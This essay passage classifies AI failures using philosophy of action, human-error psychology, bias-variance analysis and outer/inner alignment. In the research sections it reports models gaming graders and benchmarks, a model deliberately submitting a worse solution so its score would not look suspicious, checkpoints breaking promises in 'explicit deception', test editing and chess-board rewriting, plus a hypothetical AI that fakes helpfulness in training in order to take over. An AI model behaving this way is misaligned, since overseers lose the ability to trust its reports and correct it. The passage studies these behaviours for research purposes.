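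The lamp shop can make this mistake without training a model. If the system prompt still contains last year's policy and the owner switches to a model that follows instructions more faithfully, the chatbot will promise refunds more often.

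## Which kinds of mistake do theories of human action distinguish?

Philosophers and psychologists who study human action sort errors by how the person came to make them. Under this scheme, a chatbot that follows an outdated policy makes a different kind of mistake from one that ignores a current policy, even though both can write the same refund promise. Each kind of mistake has a usual remedy, which makes the scheme attractive for repairing AI systems. But the scheme describes people, who have plans and know rules, and researchers disagree about whether language models do.

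### The shopper and the detective

In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man shopping with a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. Both lists should match the contents of the basket, but when they don't, the mistake is in a different place for each list. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes Anscombe's case of a man who has butter on his list but buys margarine. He would hardly correct this by changing the word on the list to "margarine", because the mistake is in his performance. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects it by changing his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern name for this difference, "direction of fit".

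A model in pretraining is like the detective, because its prediction has to match text that already exists, including any misspellings. A model that follows instructions is like the shopper. If a user asks for five lamps under £50 and gets four, the answer has to be corrected to match the request.

The same network learns to predict text, which is like the detective's job, and to follow instructions, which is like the shopper's. The same prompt can call for either. Given "Write a polite reply to this customer", a model with no fine-tuning might continue "Keep it under 100 words", because people who post instructions online often add another one. That is a reasonable prediction, but it fails as a response to the instruction because the customer still has no reply.

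Some tasks need both standards. When a model summarizes a complaint letter, it is following an instruction and also making a record of the letter. If the user asked for 50 words and got 300, the performance is wrong even though the record may be perfect. If the summary says the customer demanded a refund when she wanted an exchange, both the record and the performance are wrong. Frost points out a similar overlap in Anscombe's example, because investigating is itself an action that the detective can perform badly.

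Every false belief is a mistake, but not every unfulfilled intention is one. Frost argues that many philosophers are wrong to read the two lists as mirror images, where beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit our intentions, and that Anscombe never read them that way. In her example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, and she denies that he makes a mistake in performance when he comes home without any. The same applies to impossible instructions. If a customer asks the lamp shop's chatbot for delivery on 30 February, the chatbot makes no mistake in failing to arrange it, but replying that the delivery is booked would be a mistake in the record.

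Anscombe also thought that a performance can go wrong without any false belief. For example, someone says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, though she knows which is which. Kimi K2.7 seems to have made a similar mistake in the Pi harness when it announced actions and then made no tool call. More facts about the task probably wouldn't have helped, since the model had already picked the action.

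### By mistake or by accident

In a 1956 lecture, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin also distinguished mistakes from accidents. The Spectator's *The philosophical puzzles of the British Socrates* retells his two examples. Your donkey and mine graze in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine. In the first case, I shoot a donkey, walk over to it and find that it was yours. In the second, I aim at my own donkey, but it steps away as I pull the trigger and the bullet hits yours. For Austin, I shot your donkey by mistake in the first case and by accident in the second.

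Suppose someone asks an AI agent to delete a folder of old test files, and a customer's files disappear. If the agent chose the customer's folder, which had a similar name, it deleted the files by mistake. If it chose the right folder, but another program had moved the customer's files there a moment before the command ran, it deleted them by accident. The list of lost files would look the same either way, so an investigator needs to know what was in the folder when the agent last looked. A more capable model might well avoid the mistake, but the deployer could better prevent the accident by locking the folder while the agent works.

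Real events often involve both a mistake and an accident. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, tests Austin's distinction between the two on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the plot. Rudrum finds that these events both challenge and vindicate Austin. In *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1956), Austin himself warns that when a mistake results in an accident, there is no point in asking which of the two "it" was.

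Austin's example is a trial from 1874. Finney, an attendant at a lunatic asylum, was bathing a patient called Watkins and asked him to get out. A new attendant distracted Finney with a question. Finney then reached down to run a clean bath, turned on the hot tap instead of the cold, and scalded Watkins to death. He told the magistrate that he "made a mistake in the tap". The judge directed the jury to ask whether there was gross carelessness or "inadvertence not amounting to culpability", which he also called an accident, and they found Finney not guilty. Austin complains that the judge treated different excuses as equivalent and never made clear what they were excuses for. He asks whether Finney was careless in turning the tap or in thinking that Watkins had got out, and whether the accident was the turning of the tap or the death. Austin thinks Finney chose the right word for each thing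 he did.

Like the judge, people who report AI failures often use one word for different kinds of failure. "The agent accidentally wiped the database" might describe a wrong belief about which database was live, a wrong command, or a correct command with an unforeseeable result, and each needs a different repair.

Austin also divides action into stages, each with its own ways of going wrong. Clumsiness and inattention affect how an action is carried out, and other faults affect how it is planned. He thought people overlooked a third stage, at which someone has the facts and the right principles but fails to put them together. In his example, someone who knows all about quadratic equations, pipes and plumbers calculates how many men a job needs and gets an answer that includes a fraction of a man. A language model makes the same error if it divides 100 passengers by 40 seats and recommends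 hiring 2.5 buses. More training in division won't correct this error, because the model's arithmetic is already right.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In the 1980s, psychologists turned this kind of sorting into a working method because they wanted to know why competent people, including pilots and power station operators, do the wrong thing.

*Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix, 2015) defines a slip as an error in performance in which the agent violates her own governing intention. The psychologist Donald Norman classified slips in 1981. In his account, a person forms an intention, the intention activates a stored routine, and the routine waits for the right moment to run. A slip can occur at any of these steps. The intention may be too loosely specified, so that someone throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. A stronger habit may take over, as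 when a driver heading for the shops ends up at work. Or a routine may run at the wrong moment, which produces spoonerisms.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, added three levels of control. At the skill level, people act smoothly and with little attention, like an experienced driver changing gear. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar kind of situation and apply a stored rule. At the knowledge level, the situation is new and no rule fits, so they have to reason from their understanding of how things work.

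The British psychologist James Reason combined these ideas in *Human Error* (1990). In his scheme, slips and lapses belong to the skill level. The plan is adequate, but the person carries it out wrongly (a slip) or her memory fails (a lapse). Mistakes belong to the rule and knowledge levels, where the person does what she planned but the plan is wrong. This sense of "mistake" is narrower than both the everyday sense and Austin's. Violations are deliberate departures from a rule, though the person may mean no harm, and many are shortcuts that everyone at a workplace takes.

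| Category | A human example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar bottles | Make the bottles look different, or make the action reversible |
| Lapse | A mechanic forgets to refit a cap after an interruption | Checklists and reminders |
| Rule-based mistake | A doctor gives the standard treatment to a patient who is an exception | Correct the rule, or train people to recognise exceptions |
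| Knowledge-based mistake | An operator misunderstands a fault nobody has seen before | Better information, more time, a second opinion |
| Violation | A worker removes a machine guard to meet a target | Change the target, the unworkable rule or the supervision |

A remedy for one kind of mistake doesn't work well for another. Teaching the nurse the difference between the two drugs won't help if she already knows it, and a reminder won't stop a worker who removed the guard on purpose.

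### One wrong number

These categories are hard to apply to a language model because a single output can fit all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number. A model could arrive at that answer in at least four ways.

| Category | How the model could come to answer 4 | Evidence for it |
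|---|---|---|
| Slip | Its reasoning settles on 7, but the reply contains 4 | The reasoning names an odd number, and most reruns of the same prompt return one |
| Lapse | The user asked for odd numbers at the start of a long conversation, and the request has stopped having any effect | Repeating the request just before the answer cures the error |
| Mistake | It takes "odd" to mean "peculiar", and picks 4 because "four" has four letters | The error recurs, and asking for "a number that 2 doesn't divide" cures it |
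| Violation | It has the request right and gives an even number for some other reason | Clearer wording makes no difference, and removing the other reason does |

In the actual case, the prompt also contained a stray block of data showing that a grader, which scores outputs automatically, rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and disregarded the user. By the user's standard, this looks like a violation. An investigator could check by editing the block to make the grader reward odd numbers, then resampling. If the answers become odd, the grader's scoring rule was determining them.

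The boundaries between these kinds of mistake are less clear than they look in the table. A model that gives even numbers a 2% chance will occasionally produce one, with no reasoning to show that it "meant" something else. The only evidence that this is a slip is what the model does in its other runs. A lapse can also start outside the model, as when a Claude Code bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning partway through its work.

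The lamp shop chatbot's mistakes fit Reason's division into rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. The chatbot makes a rule-based mistake if it applies the ordinary exchange policy to a made-to-order lamp, which the policy excludes. It makes a knowledge-based mistake if a customer describes an unusual wiring fault and it reasons to a wrong diagnosis. Adding a line to the system prompt might fix the policy error, but the shop can't write a line for every possible fault.

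### Did the model know better?

A violation is the hardest category to establish, because it requires evidence that the model understood the rule correctly when it broke it. In its work on cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST doesn't try to establish whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution broke the implicit expectations of the task. This is sensible if the only goal is a valid score. Agents taking SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, found information about the future state of the code by searching the project's history, and their scores were misleading whatever they had understood. NIST also describes work at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on "impossible" versions of common benchmarks in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. That trend makes incompetence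 a less likely explanation, but the models may still have misunderstood what was allowed.

If a model is asked afterwards whether its solution was what the user wanted, a correct answer doesn't show that it made the same judgement while working, because it can read the finished transcript and judge it as it would anyone's. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about a study that credited models with knowing when somebody is testing them. The models had only sorted transcripts into tests and real conversations. The paper compares this to an image classifier that can tell indoor from outdoor scenes, which doesn't mean that it knows whether its own computer is indoors.

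Reasoning written before the action is better evidence. In a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is hard to read as a misunderstanding. But models don't always write such things down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the odd-number case, cites the Mythos episode and also reports tests of two versions of an OpenAI model, designed to bring out this behaviour. The versions took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32%, so at least some of the actions came without the reasoning. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in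 about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to change what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that presented an invented claim as fact. One set might describe how OpenAI's graders reward a certain style of code. They chose fine-tuning because a capable model might disbelieve a claim in the prompt or recognise a test. Each claim had about 4,600 documents. The documents described only what somebody wanted, never how an AI behaved, since the model might otherwise just copy the behaviour.

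An early version of the experiment failed for an interesting reason. When a model learned that one party liked a style, it tended to infer that other parties liked it too. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please the user. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants some feature *f* and the user wants the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

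grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the user doesn't − rate of *f* when the user wants *f* and the grader doesn't

The gap is positive if a model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the user, and near zero if it ignores both. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of the user, and with an invented European law as a control.

They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three harmless choices of programming style, six pairings of parties and two directions. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed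 comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

Next they replaced programming style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. The percentages show how often it broke the promise:

| | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Gap |
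|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. In one run of the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled what both parties wanted, called its plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning, and carried it out.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The large change was in the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty. Also, some broken promises may not be violations of leadership's wishes. In one run from the programming-style experiment, the model recalled the grader's preference but not leadership's, which in Reason's terms is closer to a lapse. But the promise was in the same conversation, so forgetting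 what leadership wanted would only partly excuse breaking it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other tests, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that it had learned its role poorly and that the original model already favoured graders. Both explanations are plausible, but the check is less convincing because it needed them afterwards. A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15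 in the other. Redwood had already noticed that the model with the larger rise learned the cheating more strongly.

All this evidence about growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks and before safety training. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts a grader will reward, but it doesn't show how often o3 broke promises to its users.

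### The dispute over intention words

The words "violation", "deception" and "promise" imply intentions, and Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think that researchers use such words too freely. They compare work on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took it as evidence of language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, analysed the signs systematically, and found that trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. The researchers who believed that apes could learn language had never said what results they would expect if apes could not.

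They find the same weakness in AI research. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. They accept the study's stronger finding, that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They argue that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the truth, and that experimenters should establish that a model does this before they call its behavior deception. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires.

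This is a good objection to inferring intentions from a striking transcript, but a weaker one to the categories themselves, which can be defined by what changes the behaviour. A slip mostly disappears on a rerun, a lapse disappears with a reminder, a mistake disappears with better information, and a violation persists until the incentive changes. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking this way, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Their paired copies are also the kind of control condition Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

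An example in *Lessons from a Chimp* shows why the definition needs this kind of contrast. A tennis player calls a serve out when it was in. Summerfield and colleagues say we should find out whether he does this systematically, which would suggest cheating, or made a single mistake. But a player with bad eyesight also makes wrong calls systematically. It would be more informative to check whether his errors always favour him and whether they stop when an umpire is watching.

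The reply still uses some mental vocabulary, because "belief" is in the definition. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents about graders might also change a model in ways that nobody would call a change of belief, and Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. They concede a good deal about the actor by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model may seek the grader's approval in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

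Their definition also doesn't distinguish a model that treats the grader's approval as its final goal from one that seeks approval only so that nobody retrains it, although people usually care about this difference in each other. Both models would show the same gap as long as they expected a grader, but the second would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect it.

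## How do machine-learning researchers sort errors by source?

Machine-learning researchers can sort many errors without deciding what a model believes or intends. The textbook scheme divides a model's error rate into parts that come from the inputs, the type of model, the number of training examples and the training procedure, and each part has its own usual fix.

### Dividing up an error rate

Suppose the lamp shop trains a small program to sort customers' messages into refund requests and exchange requests, and the program gets 16% of new messages wrong. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide such a figure by comparing four rules for the same job. The best possible rule of any kind is f\*. The best rule within the family of models the developer chose is f_F. The rule in that family that does best on the n training examples is f_n, and f̃ is the rule that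 training actually produced. If R is a rule's expected error on new cases, then

R(f̃) = R(f\*) + [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(f_n)]

The sum has to come out right, because everything on the right cancels except R(f̃). R(f\*) is the irreducible error, and the three brackets are the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. (Bottou and Bousquet average these over possible training sets.) The shop's 16% might divide like this:

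| Term | In the shop's program | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 4 points: "this lamp is no good" can come from a customer who wants either thing | Better inputs, such as a form with a box to tick |
| Approximation error | 5 points: the program only counts words, so it can't tell "a refund, not an exchange" from "an exchange, not a refund" | A richer family, such as models that take account of word order |
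| Estimation error | 5 points: it learned from only 500 messages, and some patterns in them were accidents | More training examples |
| Optimisation error | 2 points: the developer stopped training early | Longer or better training |

Reducing one error term can increase another. A richer family lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because more of its rules will fit 500 messages by chance. More exact optimisation and more data both take computing time. When time is the limit, Bottou and Bousquet show that training less exactly on more examples can give better results. They compared four training methods, and those that update the model from one random example at a time were the worst at minimising the training error but gave the best results on new data.

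*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organises a long review around these terms, with a section on large language models, but defines them differently. Its estimation error is the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the family, and its terms give an upper limit on the error above f\* instead of adding up to it. Such a limit can guarantee that a model is good, but it can't show how much of the error came from each source. The full treatment of all three terms also relies on a specially structured network. The developer of a commercial language model can measure its loss but doesn't know the loss of f\*, so in practice the formula is mostly a guide to what to try next.

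The formula also takes the loss function and the source of the examples as given. If the loss measures the wrong thing, f\* is wrong too, and every fix in the table moves the model closer to it. This happened to the pretrained model that learned to repeat the myth about using 10% of our brains. The formula also leaves out changes in the environment. If the shop starts selling to hotels, which write "return" when they want a repair, the program will make more errors, but none of the four terms will change, because they all refer to the old kind of message.

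### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Another common split concerns consistency. Imagine that the shop trains its program ten times, on ten different samples of 500 messages. Bias is the error in the programs' average prediction, and variance is how widely their predictions scatter around that average. For squared error,

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is similar to approximation error, and variance is similar to estimation error, but neither pair matches exactly. Bias depends on the average trained model, which may be worse than the best model in the family, and variance includes the effect of the random starting point of training.

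Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured bias and variance in neural networks and found that both fell as the networks got wider, although textbooks often teach that larger models have less bias but more variance, so that a model can be too big for its data. A developer therefore can't conclude from a network's size alone that it has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidents of its training data.

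Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the same split to a single finished model. Instead of retraining it, they usually run it at least 30 times on the same question. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has a bias, and one that keeps changing its answer has variance. Their main measure is

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

which runs from 0 to 1. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all.

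Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questionnaires, and repairing real software. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed and compared the result with passing every check. On every task, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, although about as accurate.

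Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function, and found that making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. They concluded that failures of advanced AI on long tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

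In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure is only a ratio. A model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives one answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. In the comments, a member of the research team agreed about the broken model and said the team had reworded its summary. The summary now makes clear that the measure describes how errors divide, not how many there are.

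Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this does to the comparison between small and large models. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.000, and one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Two models each answer 100 questions ten times:

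| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 50 | 0 |
| Its other questions | 50, each right 6 times in 10 | 100, each right 9 times in 10 |
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 700 | 100 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 200 | 100 |
| Error-incoherence (approximate) | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one but gets the higher score for incoherence. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the ratio was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families they checked.

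This is a convincing reason not to say that larger models behave less consistently. It is a weaker objection to the result about reasoning length. The ratio tends to rise with accuracy, but the models were less accurate on the questions where they reasoned longest, so the arithmetic should have lowered the ratio there. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* explains that result differently, suggesting that a long argument may justify more of the available answers than a short one can. The effect would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

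The ratio is still useful for choosing a repair. If a model is right eight times in nine, the deployer can run it several times and take the majority answer, but if it is wrong eight times in nine, the majority answer will almost always be wrong too. Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini and found that variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. Voting is harder when an agent's actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database, because the agent can't repeat the action several times and then choose the majority result.

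The ratio is less informative about goals. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one task in ten, chosen at random, and does the rest properly. Its usual output is right, so all its failures count as variance, even though they all serve the same purpose. A model can also have a high bias without having a wrong goal. RobertM points out that the smallest networks in the step-by-step experiment had a high bias because they weren't able to follow the path.

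High variance does not identify a cause either. A forum post, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that a model may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have a gap in its values. The writer proposes repeating that earlier information just before the decision, then letting the model ask questions, and attributing any remaining failures to values. These tests are sensible, but the post reports no results from them.

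Fine-tuning can also cause inconsistency. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and counted the incompatible positions in each model's answers. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked to describe itself. Two other versions were fine-tuned on politically slanted economics, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought their consistency back to normal. Scattered answers may therefore come from fine-tuning as well as from randomness in how the model picks its tokens.

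### Sorting by symptom and sorting by cause

Bias and variance are useful when researchers can run a model many times. Often they have only a list of wrong answers, and the obvious first step is to sort them by type of error. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated this in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. Their method, ErrorMap, gives another language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. This analyst model lists what a good answer needed, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then groups the labels into categories, revising the categories as it processes more labels.

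They applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 main categories. The most common were:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |

Factual errors, which get much more attention from researchers, made up 5.7%. The name of a test can also mislead. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were mistakes such as miscounting or leaving out part of the answer, which have little to do with reasoning.

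Most of the categories in ErrorAtlas are symptoms, though Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present the work as finding out why models fail. One case is the question "what does tasmar contain", about a medicine for Parkinson's disease. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the inactive ingredients, so the analyst model recorded the error as a missing list. GPT-4o may not have been at fault. Someone who asks that question may well want only the active ingredient, in which case the vague question or the reference answer caused the recorded error.

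The labels are also somewhat unstable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst model's instructions, compared 100 of the resulting labels by hand, and found that a quarter were for a different error. A second language model accepted about 91% of the analyses, but agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

Surveys of hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, more often sort errors by cause. A common scheme divides the causes into data, training and inference (running the finished model). Suppose the lamp shop's chatbot gives the wrong year for the shop's opening. A local newspaper in the training data may have printed that year (data). Raters may have preferred a confident guess to "I don't know" (training). Or the model may have given the right year the highest probability, but the software picked another at random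 (inference). ErrorAtlas would classify all three as factual errors, but the repair is to correct the data in the first case, change what the raters reward in the second, and make the choice of tokens less random in the third. Researchers also have a statistical account of why pretraining produces such errors.

Anyone can sort errors by symptom by reading the answers, but sorting them by cause usually requires changing something and testing again. A developer can get evidence about causes by comparing symptom counts before and after a known change. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash and found that Pro made far fewer computation errors. Google's developers, who know how the two models differ, could learn more from that comparison than an outsider could.

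### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

The textbook formula has no term for a wrong objective or a changed environment. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have names for both kinds of failure.

Specification gaming comes from a wrong objective. In a well-known case, an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* earned points for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same few targets and never finished the race.

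Goal misgeneralisation shows up when the environment changes. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the far right in training. When they moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. The reward was correct, but going to the end had earned exactly the same rewards in training as getting the coin.

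Many researchers use the broader terms outer alignment and inner alignment for these two problems. Outer alignment means specifying a reward that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting a model trained on that reward to aim at what people want. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* begins with the familiar test of scoring the bad behaviour on the original reward. The failure is outer if the score is high, as for the boat, and inner if it is low, as for the runner that misses the coin. An agent that just falls into a pit fits neither category, because its failure is one of ability.

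Hägele and colleagues make the same division within bias. One part is the gap between the objective people intended and the one they used in training, and the other is the gap between that training objective and the model's average behaviour. They thought the objectives in their tasks had no serious faults, so their results don't measure how often an objective is wrong.

### Rohin Shah's quiz

The terms "outer" and "inner" work well for the boat and coin examples, where the reward is a short computer program. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave two harder cases to a group of more than ten full-time colleagues.

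In the first scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from conversations in which people explain what they want. Human programmers review each pull request and merge it if it is useful, which earns the AI a reward. The programmers' judgement is always correct during training. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

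The second scenario has the same training and the same correct feedback, but the AI noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more detail, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

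The answers may be defensible if people judged the first scenario by what was most likely. Someone who thinks secret plotting is improbable could reasonably guess "outer", then change the answer on learning about the plot. One reader reported thinking about it roughly this way. Rohin Shah doubted that this explained the group's answers, because he expected most of the researchers to find the plot fairly plausible. He suspected instead that people answer "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the model's thinking. Most such failures involve both, so this can't separate them. He also noted that people changed their minds quickly when they discussed the quiz, so their answers may reflect a careless habit more than a settled confusion.

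### Three definitions of outer and inner

Rohin Shah examined three ways to make the terms precise. Under the objective-based definition, a gap between the ideal and design specifications is an outer failure, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications is an inner one. To apply this to the pull requests, someone has to say what the design specification was. If it was "how useful the change is, as a programmer judges it", the useless print statements score badly and the failure is inner. If it was "whether a programmer clicks merge", they score well and the failure is outer. Both descriptions give the same rewards for everything that happened in training and differ only in situations that never came up.

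A reader replied that developers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the reward program or asking the raters. The reader's more basic objection, which Rohin Shah accepted, was that a reward nobody gave during training had no effect on the model, so it can't explain the model's behavior. For the same reason, correcting the reward only for cases that never occur in training would produce an identical model. This is a serious problem for the definition if the aim is to find causes, but less serious if the aim is to check whether a reward would be safe to use in further training.

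The generalisation-based definition classifies failures using only the feedback the model actually received. A failure is outer if some of that feedback was bad, and inner if all of it was good but the model still behaved badly later. This distinction is useful in practice because developers can fix bad feedback by changing how they give it, and bad generalisation by training on more varied situations.

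But the definition depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both scenarios are inner failures, since the programmers approved only useful changes. If it means rewarding good outputs that the model produced for good reasons, the second scenario is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work whose purpose was to deceive them. The first is then ambiguous, because the story doesn't include the AI's reasons. Real training data also contain some bad feedback, and the definition doesn't specify how much bad feedback makes a failure outer.

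The root-cause definition, Ngo's refinement of his simple test, classifies a failure by its main cause. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies to generalise in some ways rather than others. This definition avoids hypothetical rewards, but it requires a main cause, and often there isn't one. Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a trained model does. If a slightly wrong reward does harm only in a model that generalises badly, the failure comes from the interaction between the two, as with the lamp shop's vague prompt and model A.

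Ngo proposes a but-for test that measures how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected rewards had a large effect, and clearly inner if even large changes would hardly help. For example, suppose raters had approved twenty replies that promised refunds. If correcting those twenty marks would stop the lamp shop's chatbot from promising them, the failure would be outer. The *CoinRun* agent's failure is inner by this test. In its training levels, getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so no change to the reward for doing so could have taught it the difference, though putting the coin in different places could have.

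The result of this test depends on what developers are able to reward, so the label partly reflects the state of the technology. At present developers mostly reward outputs. If they learn to reward or penalise a model's internal activity as well, some failures that now count as inner will count as outer, even though the models that failed haven't changed. Ngo welcomes this, since an inner failure is easier to fix once developers can describe it as a faulty reward.

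Rohin Shah concluded that people should stop trying to classify every failure as outer or inner. His readers didn't agree on a better method. One called both scenarios inner failures, because nobody could point to a moment in training when the AI acted against the programmers' intentions and still got a reward. Another thought both were mainly failures to specify the reward, and a third saw both kinds of failure in each.

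Defenders of the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" say they still name useful parts of a plan for building a safe system. In Rohin Shah's version of the plan, developers first decide what good feedback would be, then build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the model would act badly and correct its behavior there. The second step is roughly outer alignment and the third is roughly inner alignment. Shah would rather drop both terms and talk directly about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data. An investigator can do the same by asking whether any of the feedback was wrong and whether more varied training would have prevented the failure. If the answer to both is yes, the developer needs to correct the feedback and broaden the training data.

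## When is the pretraining objective at fault?

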